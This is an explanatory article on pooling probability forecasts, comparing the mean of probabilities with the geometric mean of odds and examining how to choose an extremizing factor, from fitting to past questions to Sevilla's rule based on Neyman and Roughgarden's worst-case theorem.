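# Extremizing pooled forecasts: how to choose the factor

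## Combining forecasts, and why the average can be too cautious

Forecast aggregation combines several probabilities for one event into a single probability. Neyman's doctoral thesis in computer science, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), gives the example of a meteorologist who must tell the governor of Florida how likely a hurricane is to hit Miami. The meteorologist trusts three weather models equally, but they give 10%, 25% and 70%, and the governor wants one number.

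Forecasts are usually combined by taking some form of average, but the average is often too close to the middle. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled forecast away from the middle, and the hard part is choosing how far. The older practice is to fit the size of the push to past questions. In December 2021, the researcher Jaime Sevilla proposed computing it from the number of forecasters instead, using a theorem by the computer scientists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden.

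### Odds, log odds and two kinds of average

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.25, or 1 to 4. Log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. They are 0 at a probability of 50% and negative below that. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the event will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't. Log odds are convenient for combining evidence because the logarithm of each likelihood ratio is simply added.

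Suppose three forecasters give 10%, 20% and 30%. The mean of the probabilities is 20%. The main alternative is to average the log odds (−2.20, −1.39 and −0.85, with a mean of −1.48) and convert the result back into a probability, here about 18.6%. This is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, the n-th root of their product, and statisticians also call it logarithmic pooling. The two methods nearly agree here, but they would differ much more if the set included a far smaller forecast.

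| Forecasts | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 30% | 20.0% | 18.6% |
| 0.1%, 20%, 30% | 16.7% | 4.5% |
| 0.01%, 20%, 30% | 16.7% | 2.2% |

If the lowest forecaster says 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the mean of probabilities stays almost the same, but the geometric mean of odds falls by half. Most practical cases resemble the first row more closely. When Sevilla simulated groups of ten forecasts, the two methods typically differed by no more than 3 percentage points if the individual forecasts lay between 10% and 90%. The difference reached 18 points when the forecasts ranged from 0.7% to 99.2%.

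Comparing methods requires a measure of error. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The log score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better for both. A forecast of 20% has a Brier score of 0.04 and a log score of 0.22 if the event does not happen, and 0.64 and 1.61 if it does. Under either score, forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Some plausible measures lack this property. If the reward were the probability placed on the actual outcome, someone who believed 70% would expect 0.58 for reporting 70% and 0.70 for reporting 100%.

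The two scores differ most on very small probabilities. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.1%, the Brier score is 0.998, and after a forecast of 0.01% it is 0.9998. The log scores are 6.9 and 9.2. Counting right and wrong calls can't replace either score, because both averages of any two forecasts fall on the same side of 50%, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) proved in *Every pooling rule has its world*. Forecasts of 30% and 80% pool to 55% when the probabilities are averaged and 57% when the log odds are.

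Each score also has a matching average, the one that guarantees the largest improvement over picking one of the forecasts at random. For forecasts of 10% and 50%, the Brier score's matching average is the mean, 30%. It improves on the random pick's expected score by 0.04 whether or not the event happens, and no other number guarantees as much. The log score's matching average is the geometric mean of odds, which gives 25% and guarantees an improvement of about 0.11.

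### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

In September 2021 Sevilla argued for the geometric mean of odds as the default method. Part of the case is that this method, which is equivalent to averaging log odds, makes a group's forecast respond to new evidence as a single Bayesian reasoner's would. If the same two forecasters, at 10% and 50%, both see evidence that is three times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't, they move to 25% and 75%. The geometric mean of odds moves from 25% to 50%, as would a single person who started at 25%. The mean of probabilities also moves to 50%, from 30%, but a single person who started at 30% would end at 56%.

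This argument is weaker than it looks. If one forecaster expected the new evidence and the other did not, the evidence is a reason to trust the first more, and a sensible pool would shift weight towards that forecaster. The geometric mean is no longer consistent once the weights change. Sevilla also considered this argument less important than performance.

Averaging probabilities also discards the difference between very small ones, such as 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, though someone with inside knowledge may have good reason to give the lower number. Neyman illustrates the problem with a monster under one of three beds. One expert looks under the first bed, finds nothing, and splits nearly all the probability between the other two. Another expert does the same after looking under the second bed. Together, their findings imply that the monster is almost certainly under the third bed, yet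 the mean of their probabilities for that bed is 49.98%, while logarithmic pooling gives 94.6%.

In 2021 the geometric mean of odds had some empirical support, but not much. Sevilla relied chiefly on a 2014 study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, with about 1,300 forecasters and 69 geopolitical questions, in which it had lower Brier scores than the mean or the median of the probabilities. David Seaver found little difference between the methods in a 1978 experiment, but his groups gave probabilities between 5% and 95%, where the methods seldom disagree by much.

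*Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the opposite case. Exactly one of several experts is well calibrated and has used all the available information, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert is the good one. The probability of the event is then the average of the experts' forecasts, each weighted by the chance that its expert is the good one. If those chances are equal, this is the simple mean of the probabilities. Tammet and colleagues give the example of a question about "Cambridge", which may concern the city in England or the one in Massachusetts. If a claim has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other, and both readings are equally likely, the answer is 55%.

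The LessWrong post also objects that pooling by the geometric mean of odds can produce incoherent probabilities. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C is true, and three experts each give 50% to a different one and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds assigns 32.5% to each, which adds up to 97.5%. Rescaling each figure to a third fixes the sum, but the pooled probability of A then depends on whether anyone also asked about B and C. A practical problem is that log odds have no limit, so one careless forecaster who reports a one-in-a-trillion chance can pull the pooled probability far toward zero.

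These are good reasons not to use the geometric mean everywhere, but the mean of probabilities isn't a safe default either, since it is just as vulnerable to a careless forecast in the other direction. One commenter on the post pointed out that if nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth person says 1 in 10, the mean makes the ticket look like a bargain.

In a guide published in October 2021, Sevilla partly conceded the main point. He still recommended the geometric mean of odds for pooling people's all-things-considered views, but he recommended the mean of probabilities for models that rest on mutually exclusive assumptions. For example, one forecast of when transformative AI will arrive might assume that it will come from methods like today's, and another that it will come from brain emulation. He suggested the median when there were badly calibrated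 outliers that could not be removed. This division is workable but not sharp, since a person's considered view also rests on assumptions, and two experts may disagree because one of them has the wrong picture of the world.

### Extremizing

Neither average can leave the range of the forecasts that go into it. If every forecaster says 70%, the pooled forecast is 70%, however many forecasters there are and however different their reasons. Extremizing removes this restriction. It moves the pooled forecast further from a baseline than the plain average lies, and the extremizing factor, d, is the number that multiplies the distance. In log odds:

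extremized log odds = b + d × (mean log odds − b)

Here b is the log odds of the baseline. A factor of 1 changes nothing, and a factor below 1 pulls the forecast back towards the baseline. The usual baseline is 50%, so b is zero and the formula raises the pooled odds to the power d. The pooled 18.6% from the first example becomes 9.8% with d = 1.5 and 5.0% with d = 2.

The choice of baseline can reverse the direction in which extremizing moves a forecast. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) defines extremizing as movement away from the prior probability, which is the forecast one would make before seeing the forecasters' evidence. In Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is therefore more extreme than a 30% forecast, although it is closer to 50%. With d = 2, the pooled forecast of 18.6% rises to 32% if the baseline is 10%, but falls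 to 5% if the baseline is 50%.

Ranjan and Gneiting proved in 2010 that a weighted average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident whenever the forecasts differ, so we should generally expect the right correction to push the average outwards. (Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, and likewise for every other probability.) The covariance of a calibrated forecast with the outcome equals the forecast's own variance. Averaging several such forecasts preserves their typical covariance with the outcome but reduces the variance, because the differences between forecasters partly cancel. The best straight-line correction therefore multiplies the average's distance from the base rate by more than 1. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) extends the case for extremizing to quantities other than probabilities. It also warns against pushing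 forecasts away from 50% by habit. If the average forecast of rain is 30% and the base rate is 20%, the correction should raise the forecast.

### Shared evidence and separate evidence

How far to extremize the average depends on what information the forecasters share. Neyman shows this with a coin whose probability of heads is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Two forecasters estimate the probability that the coin will land heads tomorrow. Both start at 1/2, and each moves to 2/3 after seeing one flip land heads.

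If they watched the same flip, they have only one flip's worth of evidence, so the right pooled forecast is 2/3. Both kinds of average give 2/3, and d should be 1. If they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice and the right forecast is 3/4, which no average of 2/3 and 2/3 can produce. The forecasts are identical in the two cases, so an outsider can't tell from them alone which answer is correct.

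For separate flips, the step from 2/3 to 3/4 raises the odds from 2:1 to 3:1, which corresponds to d ≈ 1.58. This is less than 2, even though there are two pieces of evidence, because both flips are evidence about the coin's bias and their information overlaps. The first head doubles the odds of heads tomorrow. By then a coin that favours heads is already more likely, so the second head multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

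A factor equal to the number of forecasters is exactly right under a stronger condition, namely that their pieces of evidence are independent of each other given the outcome. The derivation is short. Each forecaster's log odds equal the prior log odds, b, plus the strength of that forecaster's evidence:

- forecaster i reports b + eᵢ
- the average of n reports is b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n
- the correct answer, which uses all the evidence, is b + (e₁ + … + eₙ)

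The correct answer lies n times as far from the prior as the average does, so d = n. With a prior of 50%, two independent reports of 80% should combine to 94%.

The prior matters because every forecaster has already counted it once. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* concedes this with the example of two experts who gather independent evidence and both arrive at 25%. If they started from 50%, both found evidence against the event, and the right combined forecast is 10%. If they started from 10%, both found evidence for it, and the right combined forecast is 50%. Multiplying the reported odds gives the wrong answer unless the prior is 50%. In an example from *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026), the prior is 80% and two experts both report 8/9. Multiplying their odds gives 98.5%, while counting the prior only once gives 94.1%.

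Real forecasters read many of the same newspapers but also know some things that the others do not, so their situation usually lies between d = 1 and d = n. Even a complete description of who knows what may not give a single factor. If ten forecasters each watch their own flip of the coin and all see heads, the right answer is 11/12, which corresponds to d ≈ 3.5. If seven see heads and three see tails, the right answer is 2/3, which corresponds to d = 2.5. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) criticises averaging first and correcting afterwards as ad hoc, because it teaches little beyond the size of the correction. The complaint is fair, but the alternative is to model the overlap in information directly, and someone with only a list of probabilities can rarely do that.

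The choice of d therefore depends mostly on how much information the forecasters share, but also on how well they have weighed what they know. Tammet and colleagues show that if two forecasters with independent evidence both report log odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, the right factor falls from 2 to 1. A community whose forecasts need little extremizing may share much of its information, or it may just be overconfident.

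Misjudging the overlap in either direction lowers the score. The same authors simulated pairs of forecasts and compared pooling rules by log score, in bits per question, relative to always forecasting 50%. When the two sources held independent evidence, d = 2 was exact and gained 0.415 bits. The geometric mean of odds without extremizing fell 0.070 short of that, and the mean of probabilities fell 0.089 short. In another simulation, each forecast was for a different reading of the question, as in the Cambridge example. There the mean of probabilities was exact and gained 0.060 bits, and the geometric mean of odds fell only 0.002 short. Using d = 2 fell 0.085 short, which is worse than always forecasting 50%. In both simulations, whether to extremize mattered far more than which average was used.

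## Estimating the factor from past questions

The established way to choose an extremizing factor is to find the value that would have scored best on past questions. An analyst collects resolved questions, applies the same trial value of d to the pooled forecast for each, and computes the average score. After trying many values, the analyst keeps the one with the best average score and uses it on new questions.

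Suppose the pooled forecast gave the favoured side a 70% chance on each of ten questions, and the favoured side won eight times. The forecasts were underconfident, so raising d improves both scores until 70% becomes 80%. Raising it further makes them worse.

| d | 70% becomes | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.170 | 0.526 |
| 1.64 | 80.0% | 0.160 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 84.5% | 0.162 | 0.508 |
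| 3 | 92.7% | 0.176 | 0.584 |

This transformation replaces a probability p with pᵈ / (pᵈ + (1 − p)ᵈ), which is the same as multiplying the log odds by d. In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, Han and Budescu (2022) trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Uday Karmarkar. They also describe a more general version that multiplies the log odds and then adds a constant. Machine-learning researchers call the general version Platt scaling and the multiplication-only version temperature scaling. Fitting the constant amounts to fitting a baseline, the probability that forecasts are pushed away from. If the best fit multiplies the log odds by 1.5 and adds 0.7, for example, the baseline is about 20% rather than 50%.

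### Two reasons why averages are too cautious

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives two explanations for why pooled forecasts are too cautious and need the correction that a fitted factor provides. One is random error near the ends of the probability scale. If the right forecast is 95%, a forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but as much as 95 points too low, so errors tend to pull the mean towards 50%. Suppose one forecaster gets it right and two others miss by 1.5 in log odds, in opposite directions. The three forecasts are 80.9%, 95% and 98.8%. Their mean is 91.6%, and a factor of about 1.23 would restore it to 95%. The median and the geometric mean of odds both give 95% without any correction.

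The other explanation is that forecasters stay closer to 50% because they know they have seen only part of the available evidence. This is sensible for each forecaster, but the group has seen more evidence than any one member, and averaging cautious forecasts keeps that caution. This affects the mean, the median and the mean of the log odds alike, so switching to a better average does not remove it.

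Baron and colleagues show that the same transformation can approximately correct both distortions, with different factors for the mean and the median. In principle, comparing the two factors helps to separate the causes. The first distortion doesn't affect the median, so any extremizing the median needs should be due to the second, and any additional extremizing the mean needs should be due to random error. The first distortion arguably doesn't affect the mean of the log odds either, but only if errors are roughly symmetric on that scale.

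The data came from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a geopolitical forecasting tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Han and Budescu report that Baron and colleagues found the median needed less extremizing than the mean, and experts' forecasts needed less than non-experts'. Both results fit the explanations above. Experts, for example, should be missing less of the evidence.

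Teams that share information should also need less extremizing, and the project's results suggest that they do. According to *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, the average forecast of a team of "superforecasters", the top 1% of participants each year, often needed little or no extremizing. But superforecasters were selected for accuracy as well as put into teams, which weakens this evidence about sharing. Some of the project's forecasts even needed a factor below 1.

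### The test on 69 geopolitical questions

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, derive the same correction from a model of how an expert arrives at a probability. In this model, each expert's log odds are those of an ideal forecaster, shrunk towards zero by a factor common to all experts, plus random error. Averaging the log odds cancels much of the error, and multiplying the average by d undoes the shrinkage.

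Underconfidence is a different explanation from justified caution about missing evidence. If every expert is underconfident by the same factor, a single expert's forecast needs as much correction as the pooled forecast of a thousand. If the caution reflects separate evidence, the correction should grow with the size of the group. Both explanations lead to the same formula, so we can't tell which is true from a good score for a fitted d.

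Sevilla had used this study's 69 geopolitical questions to argue for the geometric mean of odds. Extremizing gave that method the best Brier score of all the methods compared, though some of the more complex methods did better than the unextremized version.

The factor with the best Brier score lay between 1.161 and 3.921. Sevilla, in *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021), describes this range as a confidence interval, which would mean it measures how uncertain the best factor remained after 69 questions. The whole range is above 1, so the data supported some extremizing, but the best amount was still very uncertain. A pooled forecast of 70% becomes 73% at the bottom of the range and 97% at the top.

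### How overlap determines the right factor

In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Robin Pemantle and Lyle Ungar derive how far to extremize from what the forecasters know, instead of fitting it to outcomes. Their model divides all the relevant information into tiny pieces, some for the event and some against it. The event happens if the pieces add up to more than zero. Each forecaster sees the sum of one portion of the pieces and reports the probability that the total is positive.

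The model uses probit scores instead of log odds because they make the algebra simpler, and the two scales behave similarly. The probit score of a probability is the point on a standard bell curve with that much of the area to its left, so 50% has a score of 0 and 84% a score of about 1. If a forecaster has seen a share δ of the pool, the forecast's probit score is the sum the forecaster saw divided by √(1 − δ), the typical size of what remains unseen.

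Now suppose n forecasters have each seen a separate portion of size δ. Together they have all n sums, and only 1 − nδ of the pool remains unseen. The correct probit score is therefore the total of the n sums divided by √(1 − nδ). The average must move outwards because the evidence adds up and because less of the pool remains unseen than for any one forecaster.

If any two forecasters have a fraction λ of their information in common, the best factor on this scale is:

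factor = g × √((1 − δ) / (1 − gδ)), where g = n / (1 + (n − 1)λ)

We can read g as the effective number of separate sources. It equals n when nothing overlaps and 1 when everyone has seen the same things. For ten forecasters, the formula gives these factors:

| Share of the pool each has seen | Overlap between any two | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | 13.8 |
| 5% | half | 1.86 |
| 5% | nine tenths | 1.10 |
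| 15% | half | 1.97 |

The first factor is larger than the number of forecasters because the group together has seen half of the pool, so much less is left to chance for the group than for any one member. In the other cases, the factor depends far more on how much the forecasters' information overlaps than on how much each of them knows. Tripling what each forecaster knows raises the factor only from 1.86 to 1.97.

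The effect of expertise is harder to reconcile with the model. The model implies that, at a fixed level of overlap, forecasters who know more need more extremizing, yet participants in the Good Judgment Project who rated their own expertise more highly seem to have needed less. The paper suggests that such people also have more information in common. This is plausible, but it was proposed after the fact, and the finding fits equally well with Baron and colleagues' idea that experts temper their forecasts less because they are missing less information.

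### Why extremizing can still be wrong

Extremizing can make a forecast worse even if every forecaster is calibrated. Suppose two people start from 50%. They share evidence worth +2 in log odds, and each also has a private piece worth −0.5. Both report 1.5, or 82%, so their average is also 1.5. But the average counts the shared evidence in full and each private piece at half weight. The correct total is 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, or 73%, so the right factor is d = 0.67. If each private piece had been worth +0.5 instead, the right factor would have been 1.2.

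The ideal factor is the one that would reproduce the forecast of someone who had all the group's information. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar prove that, in their model, this factor varies from question to question around a centre of at least 1. When forecasters differ in how much they know, the centre is above 1, so moving the average slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to harm it. The result does not show the same for a large move. The ideal factor can take any value, and it is negative when the average is on the wrong side of 50%.

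In practice, the exceptions may be common. *Extremizing and Antiextremizing in Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* describes a Bayesian method that performed well on several public data sets while making the average *less* extreme in 18% to 73% of cases, depending on the data set. This happened much more often when the forecasts fell on both sides of the base rate. These figures are a reason to be cautious about applying one factor above 1 to every question, though they don't prove that the adjustment was right each time.

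The overlap model also makes it possible to extremize without past questions. Better-informed forecasts tend to lie further from 50%, and forecasters with the same information tend to give similar numbers. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar used these two tendencies to estimate, from the forecasts for a single event, how much the forecasters knew and how much their information overlapped. They then computed how far to extremize. They tested this on 44 superforecasters and 123 events, with about 24 forecasts per event. The mean of the probabilities had a Brier score of 0.132, the geometric mean of odds 0.128 and the new method 0.123.

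This modest gain came even though the model assumed a prior of 50% and only 23 of the 123 events happened. The comparison left out methods with a fitted factor because they need past outcomes, so it can't show whether modelling the overlap is better than fitting d.

### Factors for quantities other than probabilities

Satopää and Ungar also fitted factors to forecasts of quantities that can take any value. Such quantities have no 0% or 100% to push towards, so *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* pushes the weighted average of the forecasts away from the marginal mean, the quantity's average value across all the problems. The procedure chooses the weights, the mean and the factor together by minimizing squared error on problems with known answers.

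In one simulation, five forecasters each held between 12% and 20% of the relevant information. When none of their information overlapped, the fitted factor was 5.01. It should almost exactly match the number of forecasters in that case, because the best forecast is the sum of the five individual forecasts. Extremizing reduced the squared error of the weighted average from 0.702 to 0.197, which is practically the lowest possible.

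The second simulation kept the same five levels of individual knowledge but gave everyone 12% of the information in common. The fitted factor fell to 1.30, and extremizing only reduced the error from 0.789 to 0.776, when the best possible error was 0.684. One of the forecasters knew nothing beyond the shared information. The ideal method would add up the other four forecasts and subtract that forecaster's three times, so that the shared information counted once. Extremizing a weighted average can't do this with any factor.

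Comparing the two simulations gives the clearest evidence here that a factor is specific to a particular crowd. The number of forecasters and each forecaster's knowledge were the same in both.

### Fitting noise

The value of a fitted factor may be partly due to luck. In the ten-question example at the start of this section, suppose that the favoured side really wins 80% of the time, so that the best factor is 1.64. The analyst would fit that factor only after exactly eight wins in ten, which happens 30% of the time. After nine wins the analyst would choose d = 2.59, and after ten the fitted factor would be infinite. Judged by the expected log score on new questions, the fitted factor improves on the plain forecasts only if there were exactly eight wins, and about half the time it makes them worse.

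The problem is worst when there is only one outcome to fit. Han and Budescu fitted a separate factor to each forecast in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, using a version of the transformation for whole probability distributions. For one question about inflation, the best factor was 0.62 for one forecaster and 3.91 for another. Across 10,371 inflation forecasts, the median factor was 0.91 and the mean was 7.1. Neither the median nor the mean is suitable for new questions, because a factor fitted to a single outcome mainly reflects whether that forecast happened to be right.

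More questions help a great deal. With 69 independent questions instead of ten, the fitted factor in the same example would beat the plain forecasts roughly nine times in ten. This supports the argument by Satopää and colleagues that a formula with a single parameter is robust against overfitting, which means mistaking chance patterns in a data set for lasting ones. But geopolitical questions are often related, and 69 related questions provide less information than 69 independent ones.

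Extremizing had performed well in practice, but choosing d gave researchers an extra degree of freedom, and Sevilla worried that factors chosen in hindsight, including the one from the 69 questions, were overfitted. He wanted a grounded way to choose the factor before he recommended extremizing.

An analyst can test a fitted factor by scoring it on questions that were not used to fit it. Satopää and Ungar did this in two studies in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, and extremizing improved the forecasts in both. Their simulations used 10,000 problems for fitting and another 10,000 for testing. They also predicted the strength of 1,030 concrete samples with regression models that each used data on only some of the ingredients, and they tested the pooled predictions on samples held out of the fitting. The overlap model's test on superforecasters did not need held-out questions,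 because the method never used the outcomes to choose how far to extremize.

Testing on held-out questions can show that a factor does more than fit noise, but usually only for the same crowd. If the test questions come from the same tournament as the fitting questions, a good result does not show that the factor will suit a team that shares its notes, or a group that tends to be more or less confident. A new group of forecasters may have no resolved questions to fit. Sevilla proposed taking the factor from a theorem of Neyman's instead. After seeing a draft, Neyman told him that theory could guide the choice but that the factor should ultimately come from data.

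## Computing the factor from the number of forecasters

Sevilla's rule extremizes the mean log odds away from a baseline, using a factor that depends only on the number of forecasters, n:

d = n(√(3n² − 3n + 1) − 2) / (n² − n − 1)

The formula for the factor, d, comes from Neyman and Roughgarden's *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2022), which first appeared in November 2021. With one forecaster, d is 1 and the forecast does not change. As the number of forecasters grows, d rises quickly at first and then levels off at √3, or about 1.73.

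| Forecasters | d |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.292 |
| 3 | 1.415 |
| 5 | 1.529 |
| 10 | 1.625 |
| 50 | 1.710 |
| no limit | 1.732 |

For forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30%, the mean log odds are −1.48 and d is 1.415. Extremizing lowers the pooled forecast from 18.6% to 11.0% with a baseline of 50%, and to 13.6% with a baseline of 35.7%. Sevilla took the 35.7% from Metaculus, a public forecasting website, where it was the share of resolved yes-or-no questions that had turned out "yes".

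### Choosing the baseline

As with rain in Phoenix, the choice of baseline can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the forecast. Suppose a large group, for which d is about 1.73, has a pooled forecast of 45%. Pushing it away from 50% lowers it to 41%, but pushing it away from 35.7% raises it to 52%.

Sevilla recommended 50% as the default. He was more hesitant about a historical rate, mainly because he knew of no academic precedent, and he would use one only where it had been fairly constant. Alex Mennen, commenting on the proposal, preferred the historical rate. Mennen argued that extremizing makes sense because separate pieces of evidence have moved the forecasters away from a common prior, so pushing away from 50% should not work well if that prior is far from 50%. Mennen added that a historical rate may be somewhat arbitrary, as 50% is, but is probably closer to the forecasters'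 prior. Sevilla agreed that 50% was arbitrary.

Mennen's argument is stronger, but a historical rate depends on how people word their questions. Asking whether a law will fail instead of whether it will pass should turn a forecast of 52% into 48%. The rule does this with a baseline of 50%, but not with a baseline of 35.7% for every question. In the example above, the reversed question has a pooled forecast of 55%, which the rule raises to 69%. This implies a 31% chance of the original event, compared with 52% under the original wording. The historical rate is useful only as long as question writers keep wording their questions in the same way.

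The baseline rate must also be stable. When Sevilla resampled 995 resolved Metaculus questions, the 90% interval for the rate was 33% to 38%. The running rate, recalculated as each question was added, had a 90% interval of 28% to 37%. With d = 1.73, raising the baseline from 28% to 37% lowers the extremized value of a pooled 45% forecast from 59% to 51%.

Mennen also suggested baselines specific to each question. If a site asks the same question every year, last year's closing forecast could serve as this year's baseline. Suppose last year's question closed at 20% and five forecasters now average 30%. The rule gives 36% with a baseline of 20% and 21% with a baseline of 50%. For new questions, Mennen proposed asking people trained in calibration who know little about the subject, and telling them not to do much research. Their pooled forecast would be the baseline for the experts' forecasts.

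### What the theorem guarantees

Neyman and Roughgarden study estimates of any numerical quantity, such as next year's economic growth. In their example, growth has historically averaged 3%, and three models predict 3.5%, 1.5% and −1%. The average prediction is 1.33%, and multiplying its distance from 3% by d = 1.415 moves the estimate to 0.64%.

Each forecaster reports the expected value of the quantity given what that forecaster knows. The person combining the reports also knows the prior, here 3%, but not the information structure, which is a full description of what each forecaster might learn and how it relates to the quantity. The theorem treats the choice of pooling method as a game in which the person picks a method and an adversary then picks the information structure that makes it perform worst. A method that does well in this game is safe to use without knowing how much the forecasters'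 information overlaps.

The approximation ratio measures a method's success. It is the method's improvement over the prior, in expected squared error, divided by the largest possible improvement. If the expected squared error is 10 for the prior, 6 for the pooled estimate, and 2 for an estimate based on everyone's information, the ratio is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5.

Without restrictions on the adversary, no method can guarantee an improvement on the prior. Suppose two forecasters each see a different flip of a fair coin, and the quantity is the "exclusive or" (XOR) of the flips, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each flip is useless alone, so both forecasters report 1/2, although together they know the answer. No method can improve on the prior using only those two reports.

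One remedy is to require diminishing returns, meaning that new information reduces the error less when one already has other information. Even trusting a forecaster chosen at random then guarantees a ratio of 1/n. As forecasters join a group one by one, each adds at most the improvement they would provide alone. The solo improvements therefore add up to at least the group's total improvement, so their average is at least 1/n of it.

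But no method can guarantee more than 1/n under this condition. The adversary can use secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that lets any r people recover a secret together while any smaller group learns nothing. If r is equally likely to be any number from 1 to n, each new member adds the same improvement on average, but the individual forecasts contain no information unless r is 1.

Neyman and Roughgarden therefore use a stricter condition, projective substitutes. It applies to any two groups of forecasters, A and B, when A predicts the estimate that B's members would make by pooling all their information. If both groups then learn what some forecaster knows, A's expected squared error in predicting B's estimate must not increase.

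The XOR example violates this condition. The first forecaster can predict the second's estimate perfectly, because it is always 1/2. Once the second forecaster also learns the first flip, that estimate becomes 0 or 1, and the first forecaster can't tell which. The first forecaster's error rises from 0 to 0.25. For an example that satisfies the condition, suppose each forecaster sees a different one of two numbers, each 0 or 1, and estimates their sum. If the numbers match 60% of the time, letting the second forecaster see both reduces the first forecaster's error from 0.346 to 0.24.

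Neyman proves in his thesis that the condition holds whenever the quantity is a sum of independent pieces of evidence, regardless of which forecasters see which pieces. Sevilla considered the condition plausible for forecasting, though not certain. It can fail if one person knows that a product launch depends on a test and another knows that the test succeeded but not why that matters.

Under projective substitutes, extremizing has a better guarantee than averaging:

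| Forecasters | Random forecaster | Average | Extremized average | Upper limit for any method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.706 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.520 | 0.596 | 0.750 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.336 | 0.412 | 0.556 |
| 7 | 0.143 | 0.248 | 0.314 | 0.438 |

For large groups, the guarantees are approximately 1.866/n for the average and 2.598/n for the extremized average.

This advantage depends on knowing the prior. If the prior is unknown, no method can guarantee more than 2/n − 1/n², which is 0.36 for five forecasters, so the plain average is close to the best option. Someone who assumes a prior of 50% when the forecasters started from a different one therefore loses the guarantee. Sevilla was hesitant about the version with a historical baseline, but in this respect it is closer to the theorem than his default.

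### Where the factor comes from

The proof starts from the fact that the mean forecast is guaranteed to improve on a randomly picked one, by an amount that grows with the forecasters' disagreement. With two forecasts, using the mean lowers the squared error, on average, by a quarter of their squared difference, which is 0.04 for forecasts of 10% and 50%.

The adversary would do best if the forecasters agreed closely but were inaccurate. The projective substitutes condition limits this, because forecasts that barely differ must already improve substantially on the prior. Neyman and Roughgarden use this trade-off to derive a guaranteed ratio for each value of d, then choose the d with the highest guarantee.

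For a large group and a fixed factor d below 2, their guarantee simplifies to d(1 + √(1 − d²/4))/n, although the paper does not write it this way. It equals 1.866/n at d = 1 and peaks at 2.598/n when d = √3. The exact factor matters little near the peak, since the guarantee is about 2.49/n at both 1.5 and 1.9. The value √3 also lies within the range that Satopää and colleagues found on geopolitical questions, but so do most plausible factors.

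The factor does not grow with the number of forecasters, n, because it must work whether the forecasters' evidence is independent or identical. Suppose the quantity being forecast is the sum of n numbers, each with a prior mean of 0, and each forecaster sees one of them.

- If the numbers are independent, each forecaster reports the number they saw. The correct estimate is n times the average report, and a factor of d achieves a ratio of 1 − (n − d)²/n².
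- If the numbers are all the same, each forecaster can work out the whole sum. The average report is already correct, and a factor of d achieves a ratio of 1 − (d − 1)².

The best compromise is the factor that makes the two ratios equal, d = 2n/(n + 1). Both ratios are then 4n/(n + 1)². For five forecasters, the factor is 1.67 and each ratio is 0.556. The factor stays below 2 for any number of forecasters. If the forecasters have identical evidence, a factor of 2 overshoots the correct estimate by as much as the prior falls short of it, so the result is no better than the prior.

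### Whether the factor is optimal

Sevilla described the theorem's method as the best possible among those that multiply the distance from the prior by a fixed factor. Neyman, commenting on the proposal, likewise called 1.73 optimal in the worst case. The paper proves optimality only for two forecasters, where no method of any kind can guarantee more than 0.760. For larger groups, the formula gives the factor with the highest guarantee that the proof can establish, but a different factor might have a better worst case. For five forecasters, the paper establishes a guarantee of 0.412 and shows that no fixed factor can guarantee more than 0.556.

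Neyman later proved in his thesis that no pooling method can guarantee more than 4n/(n + 1)², even if its designer knows the information structure. In his example, each forecaster sees a private number and a number that everyone sees, and the quantity being forecast is the sum of all the private numbers plus the common one. The ideal estimate would count the common number once, but each report mixes the two numbers and nobody can separate them exactly. The best available method multiplies the average by 2n/(n + 1). For large groups, the highest possible guarantee is still known only to be between 2.598/n and 4/n.

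With 100 forecasters, the theorem guarantees about 2.6% of the possible improvement, and no method could guarantee more than 3.9%. Such a small guarantee is weak evidence that a factor near 1.73 suits an ordinary crowd, where no adversary has arranged the information. The formula also gives d = 1.625 for any ten people, whether they are strangers or colleagues who share notes.

### From expected values to log odds

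The theorem concerns expected values and squared error. It covers the mean of the probabilities if the quantity being forecast is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't. But as Neyman points out, pushing that mean away from the prior can produce impossible probabilities. If five forecasters average 90% and the prior is 50%, the extremized forecast is 111%. Working in log odds avoids this problem, but the theorem does not directly apply to log odds.

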